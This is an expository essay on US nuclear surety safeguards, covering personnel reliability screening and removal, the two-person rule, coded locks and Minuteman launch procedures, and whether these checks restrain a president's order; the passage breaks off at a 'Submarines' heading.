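# Nuclear Personnel Reliability Programs and Two-Person Rules as Checks on a Single Commander

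## Why do nuclear weapons need more than one person?

Nuclear-armed states depend on people to guard, maintain and launch their weapons, and those people can make mistakes or act without authorization. The United States has two standing safeguards against this. Its personnel reliability program (PRP) certifies people for nuclear duties, monitors them while they serve and removes anyone their commanders judge unreliable. Its two-person rule, called the two-man rule in older documents, requires at least two authorized people to be present for a critical task, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. Both grew out of work in the late 1950s, as did the coded locks that now protect the weapons.

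Nuclear weapons need more than one person partly because so many people have access to them. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, put the number with access to US weapons at about 120,000, when the arsenal was far larger than it is now. No selection process could guarantee that every one of them would stay sane, sober and loyal, so the safeguards make it unnecessary to trust any one of them completely. It is a separate question whether the safeguards also restrain the person at the top, who may lawfully order a strike.

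### Always and never

A nuclear arsenal must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and it must be impossible to use otherwise, whether through accident, theft, madness or mutiny. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these demands the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* traces the "always" to the common belief that deterrence rests on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack, and the "never" to the wish for political control. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the view of Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, that US commands "have been asked to do the impossible". They had to stand ready to destroy a vast range of Soviet targets at any hour, on any day of the year, while also meeting the "never" demand.

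Official definitions cover both preventing unauthorized use and keeping weapons usable when their use is authorized. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) defines surety, the umbrella term for safety, security and control, as measures that rule out accidents, unauthorized detonation and "degradation of weapon effectiveness". The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order that binds the laboratories and plants that support the stockpile, covers both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". Denial means any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when the proper authority wants it to. Officials must check whether a control that helps one part of surety harms another, and document the trade-off.

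Engineers ran into such trade-offs early. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired safety engineer, describes an early mechanical safety device for a warhead, which a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had designed in a hurry. It worked in development tests in ordinary air, but the inside of the warhead held no oxygen, and this increased the friction between sliding metal surfaces until the spring-driven motor could no longer turn the mechanism. The device, meant to prevent an accidental explosion, could therefore keep the warhead from exploding when intended, and the repair was costly.

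The navy rejected a safeguard for submarine missiles on similar grounds. It insisted on a removable component for some shipboard weapons, and a local commander held this part until the decision to fire. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published Stevens's history, this arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would reduce readiness. Delegating authority to fire involves a similar trade-off. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger strategic stability when they let lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, though such delegation helps ensure that somebody can still respond.

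### What screening, a second person and a lock each add

Screening lowers the chance that any given person with access is dangerous. *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, as reproduced by The President and the Bomb, covers people who handle the weapons and also those who work with command systems or with the material that controls and authenticates orders. A certifying official, either the commander or a delegate, decides whether a person may hold a nuclear duty position. Withdrawing that approval is called decertification.

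The two-person rule guards against people whom screening misses. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) require at least two authorized persons during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to recognize incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements. Under the same rules, units must keep the total number of people to the minimum that the operation needs, since each additional person with access adds risk.

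A hypothetical example shows how requiring a second person reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose that one person in a thousand would misuse a nuclear weapon if given the chance, or 120 people out of 120,000. If two people must act together, and bad intent in one is independent of bad intent in the other, both would be willing to misuse the weapon in only one pair in a million. Now suppose that each person also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to act on a valid order. Requiring two people roughly doubles the chance of failure, to about one in five hundred. The rule makes misuse far less likely while adding only a modest risk that a valid order won't be carried out, which helps explain why the armed forces accepted it.

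The weak assumption in a two-person rule is that the two people act independently. Two people on the same shift share the same boredom and often the same grievances, and one can persuade or threaten the other. One person's expertise can also make the other useless as a check. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with access to secret information about a weapon's vulnerabilities, including ways to bypass its protections, from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Presumably such a person could do something that the partner would not recognize as wrong.

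A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a code from higher authority. It guards against a conspiracy on site in a way that screening and a second person cannot, because recruiting more people there does not give the conspirators the code. This protection lasts only as long as the code is kept away from the site. Abrams expected commanders in a crisis to release codes for shorter-range weapons to the people in the field, to avoid delay if the order to use the weapons came.

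### How the safeguards began

In the early years, keeping the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon did much to prevent unauthorized use. The first weapons had removable nuclear capsules, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held until the president ordered their release to the armed forces. In the mid-1950s, the laboratories developed "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissile material built in. These suited forces on high alert, but civilians could no longer prevent their use by withholding a capsule.

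Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, took up the problem in early 1957. According to Stevens, Quarles's concerns led to a military board that examined 14 sealed-pit weapon projects in under two months and made 18 recommendations. The Air Force then set up its own safety study group, which issued 13 reports within a year. Stevens briefed that group on a missile warhead in January 1958, and the group's secretary wrote in the proceedings that anyone who knew the warhead's circuits and had a handful of equipment, a little time and the intent could set off a full-scale nuclear explosion. He added that this was true of every other warhead the group had investigated.

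Sandia's engineers responded with switches that would close an arming circuit only once the weapon sensed that it was in flight. The Army's design agency objected that the switches might interfere with its own arming equipment. Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a member of the Air Force group, concluded from the studies that hardware alone could not provide the extreme safety that nuclear weapons needed, so the group had to count the disciplined behavior of the people around the weapons as part of the system. Stevens considers this idea crucial to the first military screening scheme, the Human Reliability Program, and to the two-man rule.

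From 1957 to 1958, the Air Force consulted a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists about human fallibility. According to Abrams, they concluded that effective screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that human fallibility made it impossible to safeguard every act involving nuclear weapons. In October 1958, Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working for the Air Force, published a study that contributed to the formal screening of people in critical positions. The study also suggested a lock sealed inside the warhead, perhaps the first description of what became the permissive action link (PAL).

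Practice followed quickly. From 1959, bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear arm, carried a "war-peace switch", with which a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. In 1960 the Department of Defense adopted four surety standards. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* describes them as substantively unchanged until the reissue of 2024, which added digital threats. They call for measures to prevent:

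- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident;
- deliberate arming, launch or release, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
- inadvertent arming, launch or release;
- unauthorized access or action, physical or digital, that could lead to loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized use.

In these standards, the department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no "absolute assurance" that it will not occur.

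A Sandia report of October 1961 recommended both a two-man rule and coded controls. By then there was a new worry about US weapons in allied countries, where foreign forces were about to train with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the US weapons in Europe. The navy resisted for much longer, and its submarine missiles still had no PALs when Abrams wrote in 1986.

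### Three dangers

Nuclear planners have to worry about a lone subordinate who acts without orders, a group that acts without orders, and a lawful commander who gives a reckless or illegal order. A safeguard that works well against one of these may do nothing about another.

The two-person rule is meant to stop a subordinate from acting alone. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes its purpose as reducing the risk from "a single deranged officer" or an unauthorized civilian. In *Two-man rule*, the historian Wellerstein (2018) quotes the Air Force's stated goal of ensuring that "a lone individual" cannot perform an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. On the Titan II missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to work both.

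Groups are harder to guard against, and the missile submarine was the standard example in the 1980s. Without PALs, a captain and several of his officers could decide to launch without orders. The navy claimed that at least 30 of the crew had to cast their "votes" before a weapon could fire, though Abrams noted that others thought the number was lower. Either way, only the crew's refusal could stop a captain determined to launch. A code held ashore prevents the crew from firing without it, even if everyone aboard agrees to launch.

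The safeguards were not designed to stop a reckless president. The Department of Defense calls the president the "sole authority" for the use of US nuclear weapons, and its definition of deliberate unauthorized use includes a nuclear detonation "not authorized by the President". A detonation that the president did authorize therefore falls outside the definition, however rash the decision. The definition does not address whether the order was legal. Under the Department of Energy's category of denial, a technician who secretly disabled a warhead because he feared what a president might do with it would be committing one of the acts that the safeguards exist to stop.

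Davis (2019) argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that US modernization should put more emphasis on assuring control, avoiding accidents and avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" of the weapons. Unwise use is a separate danger because nuclear forces that had no accidents and followed every order could still carry out a terrible decision.

### The many hands

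The safeguards might still restrain a commander as a side effect. An old argument in political thought holds that rulers have little power of their own because they depend on soldiers, clerks and officials, who could stop obeying. A many-hands check works this way because an order has no effect unless several people cooperate. No president can personally fly a bomber or turn the keys in a missile bunker. If a launch really did take 30 votes aboard a submarine, someone could refuse at up to 30 points.

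A commander can need subordinates to carry out an order without being restrained by them. A subordinate can restrain the commander only if four conditions all hold. He must be able to block the order, which someone who relays one of several copies of a message cannot do. He must know enough to judge the order and have time to do so. The commander must also be unable to bypass or replace him easily.

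The two-person rule comes close to providing all of this for two partners on a maintenance team. Either partner can halt the work or raise the alarm, both understand the task well enough to spot a wrong step, they usually have time to object, and neither may continue alone.

The same people are much worse placed to judge an order from above. The 1996 safety rules forbid them to use a weapon without a "valid, properly authenticated" order. Authentication can show where an order came from but not the reasons for it, so a crew may be certain that the president wants a strike without knowing whether the strike is sane. The PRP standards that Abrams lists include a positive attitude toward nuclear weapon duty, and a poor attitude is a ground for disqualification. An officer who voices doubts about ever launching may therefore be replaced in peacetime, long before any order arrives.

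## How does a reliability program choose and remove people?

Before a lieutenant can join a US Air Force missile crew, a commander has to be satisfied about the lieutenant's health, debts, drinking, loyalty and attitude to the work. The basic rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual that every armed service must follow. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the manual with the service's own additions.

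### Getting in

Screening starts with the post, which the Department of Defense classes as "critical" or "controlled" if it involves nuclear weapons. People in critical posts have access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed, can directly or indirectly cause its use, or handle the codes and messages that authorize a strike. They include missile crews, bomber crews, submarine captains, and staff officers who handle emergency action messages, the coded orders that tell crews to carry out a strike. Controlled posts are for people who have access without that technical knowledge, such as crane operators, and for those who guard the weapons. Clerks and cooks without access don't need to be certified. Visitors don't either, as long as their escorts are certified and could recognize an unauthorized act.

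*DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), the Department of Defense policy instruction above the manual, requires the lieutenant to be a US citizen. His critical post also requires eligibility for Top Secret information, while a controlled post requires only Secret. If his background investigation is unfinished, he may receive an interim certificate, but his unit may not pair him with another interim certificate holder in a two-person team. The manual allows interim certificates for controlled posts too, but the Air Force no longer does.

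The Air Force begins screening a service member selected for nuclear duty before he moves to his new unit. A central office, the Administrative Qualification Cell, reviews his records and should reach a decision within 60 days of his notice of assignment. His future commander does not have to rule on a file that raises no concerns, and the cell can disqualify a lieutenant or captain whose file does without consulting that commander. After the review, his old unit monitors him until he arrives at the new one.

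The next step is a medical review, in which a military doctor, another qualified clinician, or someone they have trained reads the candidate's health and dental records. The clinician evaluates the candidate in person only if the records are inadequate, and brings in a mental health specialist only if there are signs that one is needed. Abrams criticized much the same arrangement in 1986. He wanted every candidate to have a physician's examination, an interview to assess emotional stability, and a standard personality test that takes about two and a half hours. He also noted that mental health clinics kept separate records, so a candidate's main file might not mention past treatment. People in the program must now let officials review their mental health, police, employment and credit records, but the department still doesn't require an examination or a personality test for everyone.

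The certifying official reads the lieutenant's personnel file and then interviews him in person. The interview can't be part of a routine briefing for newcomers. The official explains the standards and the duty to report one's own problems and those of colleagues, and forms an opinion of the lieutenant. The Air Force also requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after a first certification, so an officer can be certified before he takes the test.

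Few facts about a candidate lead to automatic rejection. The manual covers nine areas of concern, including dishonesty, debt, crime, alcohol, sexual harassment and misuse of computers, and lists mitigating circumstances for most of them. Heavy debt counts against a candidate because he might break the law to raise money, but the official can discount debts that arose from a divorce or a medical emergency. Cannabis use before joining the service does not necessarily disqualify a candidate. A candidate who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks is permanently disqualified unless the head of his service later makes an exception. Otherwise, the official must make an "overall common sense judgment" of the whole person.

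### Watching and removing

After certification, the lieutenant enters what the manual calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official, with help from the lieutenant's supervisors and fellow officers, must observe him on and off duty often enough to judge him. Under the Department of the Air Force's rules, the lieutenant must report anything that might affect his own reliability, including medical treatment by telephone or video, and tell a clinic that he is in the program before it treats him. He must also report colleagues whose behavior worries him. If he doesn't, the commander may treat that as a reason to doubt his reliability too.

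Other checks don't depend on anyone speaking up. All certified Air Force members take a drug test each calendar year. Security officials also check them for adverse information on an ongoing basis, a process called continuous vetting, and members fill in a new security questionnaire every five years. Members who are out of their commander's sight for more than 60 days go through a records check and another interview when they return. If a clinician prescribes a drug that could impair a member's judgment, the commander must hear of it at once.

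Abrams found that the program in the 1980s had no formal system of monitoring or regular review. It relied on people to report on themselves and one another, which he thought camaraderie and peer pressure would discourage. Yearly drug tests and continuous vetting now partly address this problem. They are good at finding drugs, arrests and debts, but much less likely to reveal an officer who has become despondent or is secretly planning something. To notice those changes, the program still depends on the people who work beside him. Abrams also wanted commanders to build more cohesive crews, because he thought cohesion was probably the most important influence on how well a team performed, but members of a close crew may be slower to report one another.

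When a concern surfaces, the certifying official can suspend the lieutenant from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend this in three-month steps to a year. The official must suspend him for suspected suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete, and must at least suspend him after any alcohol-related incident. In the Air Force, the official must decertify him by the end of the year if the problem still affects his reliability.

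Two officials must agree to decertify the lieutenant. If the certifying official decides that he no longer meets the standards, that official has 15 working days to give him the reasons in writing. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case, may ask the lieutenant for his side, and has another 15 working days to announce a conclusion. If the reviewing official agrees, the lieutenant loses his nuclear post and the decision goes on his permanent record. He can return only if the cause no longer exists and the head of his service, or an office acting for the head, approves. After a removal for alcohol use disorder, he must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

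Both departments say that decertification is not a punishment and need not count against someone in other work. The Air Force adds that commanders shouldn't use the program to remove people merely to avoid risk. The program relies on people to report their own drinking or depression, and they are unlikely to do so if they expect to suffer for it. Yet an officer who reports himself may still lose the job he trained for, so some incentive to hide a problem remains.

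Revisions since 2014 have changed the program's administration more than its standards. The 2015 manual replaced a 2006 regulation, and its latest amendment, in 2022, only updated references and office names. The 2016 instruction replaced one from 2012 and gave the policy a broader name, "reliability assurance". The manual allows each service to write separate reliability rules for the people who guard the weapons, and the Air Force now runs a parallel program for its security forces with the same essential elements. The Air Force's 2024 supplement, which replaced a 2018 version, added the Space Force and was intended to let certifying officials decide more efficiently. The qualities officials look for remain close to those Abrams listed from the 1981 rules.

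The Department of Energy runs a separate Human Reliability Program for people at its sites who work with nuclear explosives or significant quantities of weapon material. Under Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, they need recertification every year, which requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review by the department. The medical assessment includes a psychological evaluation, which is close to what Abrams wanted for the military. They also face random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. The department is more lenient than the armed forces about hallucinogens. It bars anyone who has used them in the past five years or has ever had a flashback from them, while the military bars anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks.

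### What a high removal rate means

Abrams gathered the Defense Department's annual figures for 1975 to 1984. In an average year about 112,000 people held posts in the program. Over the ten years, commanders decertified 51,199 people, or about 5,100 a year. Drug abuse accounted for 33 percent of the removals, alcohol abuse for 9 percent, and psychological, behavioral or physical traits for 22 percent. The rest, a little over a third, were on other grounds, including negligence, criminal convictions, contempt for authority and poor attitude.

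About 4.6 percent of people were removed each year, but a newcomer's chance of eventually losing his certificate was higher, because most people served for more than a year. Abrams estimated that chance by multiplying the yearly rate by the length of service, which gives 9 percent for two years, 14 percent for three and 18 percent for four. This method slightly overstates the risk, since people who are removed early don't serve a full term. At a steady yearly rate, about 17 percent of those who passed the screening, or roughly one in six, would be found unfit within four years of service.

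Abrams called these figures disturbing. He thought they showed that screening was imperfect and that many unstable people were handling nuclear weapons at any one time. He also suspected that commanders were catching only the most obvious or unlucky cases. A defender of the program could take the same figures as proof that it worked, since those 51,199 people were no longer near the weapons.

The removal rate alone can't show how many unreliable people are still at work. If commanders remove 50 of 1,000 certified people in a year, they may have found everyone who was unreliable, or they may have found only 50 of 200 and left 150 in place. If the rules are very strict, many of the 50 might never have posed a danger. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because a commander who never looks for problems will remove hardly anyone. Abrams described commanders who kept people they knew to be unfit because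 they were short of staff.

Not all removals mean that the initial screening was wrong. A recruit who is sober at 20 may be drinking heavily at 23, and no interview could have found a problem that did not yet exist. Programs use continuing evaluation to find and remove people whose problems develop after they are admitted.

Abrams compared the program with the US Army in Europe. Drugs and alcohol accounted for 42 percent of removals from nuclear duty and 27.5 percent of the army's discharges there. He noted that the army there screened its soldiers more loosely. The difference in percentages doesn't show that drug and alcohol abuse was more common among nuclear personnel, because a commander can take someone off nuclear duty for conduct that would not end an ordinary soldier's career. This alone would raise the share of removals attributed to drugs and alcohol.

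The trend is also hard to interpret. Drugs and alcohol led to an average of about 2,150 removals a year over the decade, but Abrams gave a figure of 1,400 for the most recent year he mentioned. Surveys suggested that drug use was falling throughout the armed forces, so there may have been fewer users to catch, but less vigilance could also have reduced removals.

A measure of unreliability that doesn't depend on commanders' decisions would help. Testing everyone, or a random sample, provides such a measure for drug use. If the tests found many users whom neither supervisors nor peers had reported, that would be evidence of poor detection. No comparable measure exists for bad judgment or disloyalty. Abrams could find no independent evaluation of the program and wasn't sure that the military had ever carried one out. The services must still send the Defense Department yearly totals of the people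 they certify and decertify, with the reasons for removal. Those totals can reveal a sudden rise in drinking, but like the figures from 1975 to 1984, they depend on commanders' decisions.

### Judgment and willingness

The qualifying criteria give some indication of how the people who stay would respond to an order, which the figures don't measure. The Department of Defense wants people who are dependable, alert, technically proficient and able to adapt to changing conditions, including emergencies. They must have emotional stability, integrity, "sound judgment" and "allegiance to the United States", as well as the "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" that the older rules required.

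The allegiance requirement is meant chiefly to keep out spies and saboteurs. The 2016 instruction's definition of reliability includes "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance to the United States". "Unquestioned" most naturally means that nobody has cause to doubt the person's loyalty, not that he must never question anything. And the loyalty is to the country, so an officer could in principle have it and still refuse an order that he believed would destroy the country for no reason.

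The requirement of a positive attitude has more bearing on obedience, but neither the manual nor the instruction defines it. It could mean only that an officer takes a tedious job seriously, which is sensible to ask of someone who may spend years on alert underground. It could also mean that he accepts nuclear deterrence as legitimate, or that he is ready to launch when a valid order comes. The certifying official decides which of these to look for. He also has wide discretion over removal, because he must decertify anyone whose reliability he has lost confidence in.

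The manual lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" under emotional, mental and personality disorders, alongside entries such as failing to take prescribed medication, so a commander could treat moral doubts about launching as a sign of instability. The form for the yearly totals has no separate line for attitude, so even complete figures would not show how many people left because they voiced such doubts. Major Harold Hering, for one, lost his Air Force career in the 1970s after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

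The manual's guidance on "sound judgment" is about judgment in everyday life. The warning signs are lies, broken rules, bad debts, heavy drinking and criminal friends. A person of good judgment may also be more likely to notice that an order is mad, but the manual doesn't require officials to find out whether a candidate could recognize an illegal order, or what he would do if he received one. An officer could have an excellent record on every point without ever having considered the question.

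So the program selects for both judgment and willingness, but the judgment it can observe is mostly self-control and respect for rules. These qualities make an unauthorized launch less likely, because a person who might attempt one is probably impulsive, intoxicated, disloyal or open to blackmail. It is less clear how they affect an officer's response to an order from the president. A sober and honest officer may be better able to refuse an illegal order than one who is drunk or afraid of exposure. He can also have a positive attitude to his duty and believe that it includes refusing such an order.

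Even so, selection for willingness could greatly reduce the number of people who would refuse. Suppose that one candidate in ten would refuse an order that seemed insane, and that interviews and later observation removed nine in ten of them. Only about one in ninety of the remaining people would refuse. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a candidate who has learned what the interviewer wants to hear can hide his doubts. But it is fairly clear that selection makes refusal less likely, since the program gives commanders no reason to keep people who might not act on a valid order.

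### Who escapes screening

The program extends to very senior officers, but its coverage is less complete toward the top of the chain of command. The Air Force's second-ranking officer certifies the heads of its major commands. The commander of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's long-range nuclear forces, certifies the generals and admirals who serve as emergency action officers on the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles from the air, if they have no program of their own. But commanders above the level of a wing, a unit that typically runs a single base, may certify others without being certified themselves, unless their own post requires it.

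The president is not screened. The Department of Defense manual applies to the department's own organizations and the people who work for them, and its table of typical posts includes submarine captains and crane operators but not the president. The president seems to fit one definition of a critical position, which covers anyone on nuclear duty who can "directly or indirectly cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon". But the program relies on superiors to judge their subordinates, and the president has no superior to act as certifying official. A missile officer arrested for drunk driving would come off nuclear duty while his commander investigated, but a president arrested for the same offense would keep the power to order a strike unless someone used the constitutional procedures for removing a president or declaring one unable to serve.

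## How does the two-person rule work, from storage to launch?

An officer who has passed every check in the reliability program still may not be alone with a nuclear weapon. The two-person rule applies to the technicians who repair a missile, the couriers who carry its codes and the officers who turn the launch keys. The best documented case is the Minuteman III, the Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile, which two-officer crews control from underground launch centers.

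### Pairs, locks and seals

Members of a two-person team need more than certification. The U.S. Air Force (2020) requires a commander to authorize each member and a supervisor to verify that member's qualifications. Each member must hold a current certification, have completed nuclear surety training and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to spot the other's errors, so a certified guard and a certified technician could not work as a pair on a missile's guidance set unless the guard knew enough to notice a wrong step.

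Such teams work in "no-lone zones", areas that nobody may enter alone. The rule is violated if a lone person there has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or one of its critical parts, even if he touched nothing. One partner may go briefly out of sight if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible, and a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. A partner who sees something wrong must act at once to stop it, and must report it.

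Anyone who doesn't qualify for the team can enter only with a two-person escort, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot be the partner of someone inside. The pair must keep watch until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. The Air Force allows exceptions to the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but an exercise of the war plans does not count as such an emergency.

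Critical parts also need protection when no two-person team is watching them. The Air Force can store them in a reinforced vault or container inside a no-lone zone, secured with two locks so that no one person can open it. Motion detectors there report to a staffed post elsewhere. The Air Force can instead fit a part with a tamper detection indicator, which shows whether anyone has had access to the inside. The indicator can't prevent sabotage, but it can alert the next team to investigate the part.

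The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) add further precautions for work at missile silos. Technicians must lock a safety switch in its safe position as soon as possible after they enter the launcher. Before a simulated launch test, a pair who did not prepare the silo must inspect it and confirm, among other things, that their colleagues disconnected the first-stage ignition cable. Two partners who have worked together all day may make the same mistake, and a fresh pair is more likely to find it.

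### Splitting the codes

Because two partners could still conspire, U.S. Air Force missile rules prohibit any individual, courier team or installation team from having simultaneous access to any combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal the information needed to enable or launch a weapon. Two people must control any device that holds readable launch codes until someone overwrites, replaces or destroys the data.

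The Air Force also separates knowledge of the codes from access to the equipment that uses them. Someone who has seen the current codes, or had access to the computers that prepared them, needs an escort to enter a launch center or silo where those codes are in use.

The codes come from outside the missile bases. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public affairs article, the president and the missile crews both receive them from US Strategic Command and the National Security Agency. Before a base prepares a squadron's code materials, its computer must verify check numbers that a Strategic Command computer has calculated.

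Changing the codes is slow manual work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* describes the yearly change at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where one squadron replaced the codes at five launch centers and 50 silos. The squadron could do only about ten a day because a team had to go down to each missile.

### Taking over a launch center

Each Minuteman squadron has five launch centers. University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, which relies mainly on information from a retired chief master sergeant, describes one as the squadron command post and the other four as primary centers. Each crew is normally responsible for ten missiles but can take on more if another center fails.

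Before an arriving crew can enter, the guard above ground gives the crew below an authentication code, which confirms his identity and that nobody is coercing him. Inside, the new officers review the state of the missiles and examine the seals on the launch equipment for signs of tampering. A small red safe holds the launch keys and the documents for authenticating messages. The officers check that nobody has interfered with these, then close the safe with two combination locks of their own, so that neither officer can open it alone.

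In the early years of Minuteman, both officers had to stay awake in the launch center, so two crews shared a tour of about three days in 12-hour shifts. One officer may now sleep, but both must be awake when, for example, the authenticators are out of their locked container, a seal is in doubt or someone may have compromised a code. Both must also be awake if the blast door is not secure, a rule that two crews broke in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *leaving the door open to more scrutiny*.

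### From message to key turn

A launch order reaches the crew as an emergency action message, by voice or as text. Both forms have the same layout, and the officers copy a spoken message onto a template. They check that the message is complete and that each part is valid for that type of message. If something is missing or garbled, they can get a repeat from another source, including another launch center. An old saying among crews was that they should act on a valid and authentic message even if the cook brought it down with lunch.

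The officers then check whether the order is genuine. They open the safe together and take out a sealed authenticator, which holds code values that must match those in the message. The codes for a launch order work only once, and nobody may see them before the crew needs them. Any damage to the container invalidates it immediately, and the crew uses a designated replacement. The U.S. Air Force requires both officers to authenticate the order before they send a command to enable or launch a missile.

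A match is strong evidence that the order came from someone with the proper codes, but it is not evidence that the order is wise or lawful. The officers also don't have to assess the target, although the legality of a strike may depend on what the target is. For safety design, the U.S. Air Force considers targeting data from national command channels "valid upon receipt". When crews check a missile's target each day, its computer reports the target by number.

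Crews train to respond without deliberating. The University of Arkansas Press account says that the standards called for automatic actions with no margin for error, and that crews took tests on the war orders at least monthly. Wiese writes that the reliability program weeds out people more likely to attempt a launch without the president's order, and also those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". Wiese's article explains what a "positive attitude" means more bluntly than the program's manual does, but it is a public affairs article and does not set policy.

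Once the crew has a genuine order, it enables the missiles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes a "positive enable system" that requires specific coded inputs before an intercontinental missile can launch. One officer Wiese interviewed compared enabling to cocking a pistol. The crew must enter the right code, and a decoder inside each missile must accept it. The officers must leave the enable and launch switches at their normal settings until an authenticated order directs otherwise.

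The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the last steps at Delta One, a Cold War launch center that is now part of a historic site. Each officer put a launch key into a console and strapped into a chair. The commander read out the codes one character at a time, and the deputy verified and repeated each one. Then they turned their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. According to Wiese, officers in the current system must simultaneously turn a key and three other launch switches.

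At the key turn, the officers verify only that they are following the order correctly and in coordination with each other. Either officer can withhold the vote by not turning the key, but there is little time to think. According to the Park Service, the Delta One crew would have finished its work in less than five minutes, and the missiles would have reached their targets about half an hour later.

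### Votes and the inhibit command

The crew members turn their keys together to send a launch vote. According to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a vote can go to any number of missiles in the squadron, and two different votes enable a launch. The other vote normally comes from a second launch center, whose officers have independently authenticated the order and turned their own keys. So four officers would normally have confirmed that the order is genuine before a missile launches.

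The other crews in the squadron can stop an unauthorized launch by sending an inhibit command. They must immediately begin procedures to send one if their equipment indicates an unauthorized command to enable or launch a missile. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two centers to be able to monitor and inhibit every operational missile in the squadron. If a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command and has not already shut itself down, a team must lock its safety switch in the safe position or install safing pins.

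According to the University of Arkansas Press account, crews tested the enabling equipment in their daily checks with a substitute code, so that the test could not arm a missile, but tested the inhibit function with the real code to be certain that it would work.

It is less clear what happens if only one crew votes. Wiese quotes a code controller as saying, "One crew can't launch by themselves." But the U.S. Air Force's missile rules also provide for a "one-vote timer", which must run for at least 30 minutes to give other centers time to recognize and inhibit a single launch command. The rules don't specify what a missile does when the timer runs out. The timer suggests that a lone vote might eventually take effect if no other crew inhibited it, though this is an inference from the wording. Such a design would make sense in a force that had to carry out an order after an attack had destroyed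 most of its launch centers.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the minimum time at six hours for one version of Minuteman, and at 30 minutes for the other version and for the Peacekeeper, which the Air Force has since retired. The 2023 rules, which cover only Minuteman III, set a single minimum of 30 minutes.

The Air Force takes further precautions when only one center in a squadron can still monitor and inhibit the missiles. The crew there must normally remove the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the inhibit code, so that it can stop a launch but not start one. At advanced states of readiness, higher headquarters can allow launch codes back into the center, but a launch still requires two full crews. Both crews must be on duty there together, with at least two of the four officers awake, and both must authenticate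 an order before acting on it.

The inhibit command is a much weaker check on a launch the president did order. Wiese reports that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, and presents this as an advantage because it helps guarantee that a valid order succeeds. A crew that objected to an authentic order could refuse to vote, but could not block the strike alone if enough other crews were willing to carry it out.

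### Launch from the air

A launch might go ahead even if every underground crew refused, because an aircraft can also send the commands. The airborne launch control system was designed to work after an attack on the ground centers. Wiese adds that it could launch the missiles even if all the officers in the missile complex were compromised. An airborne center can also supply the second vote when only one ground crew has voted.

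The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) apply to the Navy's E-6 aircraft under a July 2016 agreement between the two services. *Nuke Field Vigilance* names the E-4B as the airborne backup, but the official rules are better evidence of current practice.

Normally, the airborne crew cannot command the missiles. The underground crews must keep a "hold-off timer" from reaching zero until their emergency procedures authorize airborne access. The airborne crew gains access if the underground crews allow it, or by default if a silo loses communication with its launch centers. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* discusses reports that officers must routinely enter a "stand down" command, and argues that the system is far from automatic. The command probably resets the hold-off timer. If so, failing to enter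 it would let the missiles accept instructions from the aircraft, but people on board would still have to send them.

The airborne crew works under similar controls. The U.S. Air Force splits the cryptographic data that the launch equipment needs into two halves, and only one half may fly on the aircraft unless both are loaded into the equipment. Two locks then secure the equipment, and one person must not be able to open both. Members of the airborne missile crew may not also be custodians of certain code documents. The crew must keep the launch control switch off until it has authenticated an execution order.

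The airborne officers have even less information than the officers underground. They receive no status reports from the silos and must coordinate with the launch centers by radio. They too verify that the order is authentic, but they are no better able to judge whether it is justified.

### Submarines

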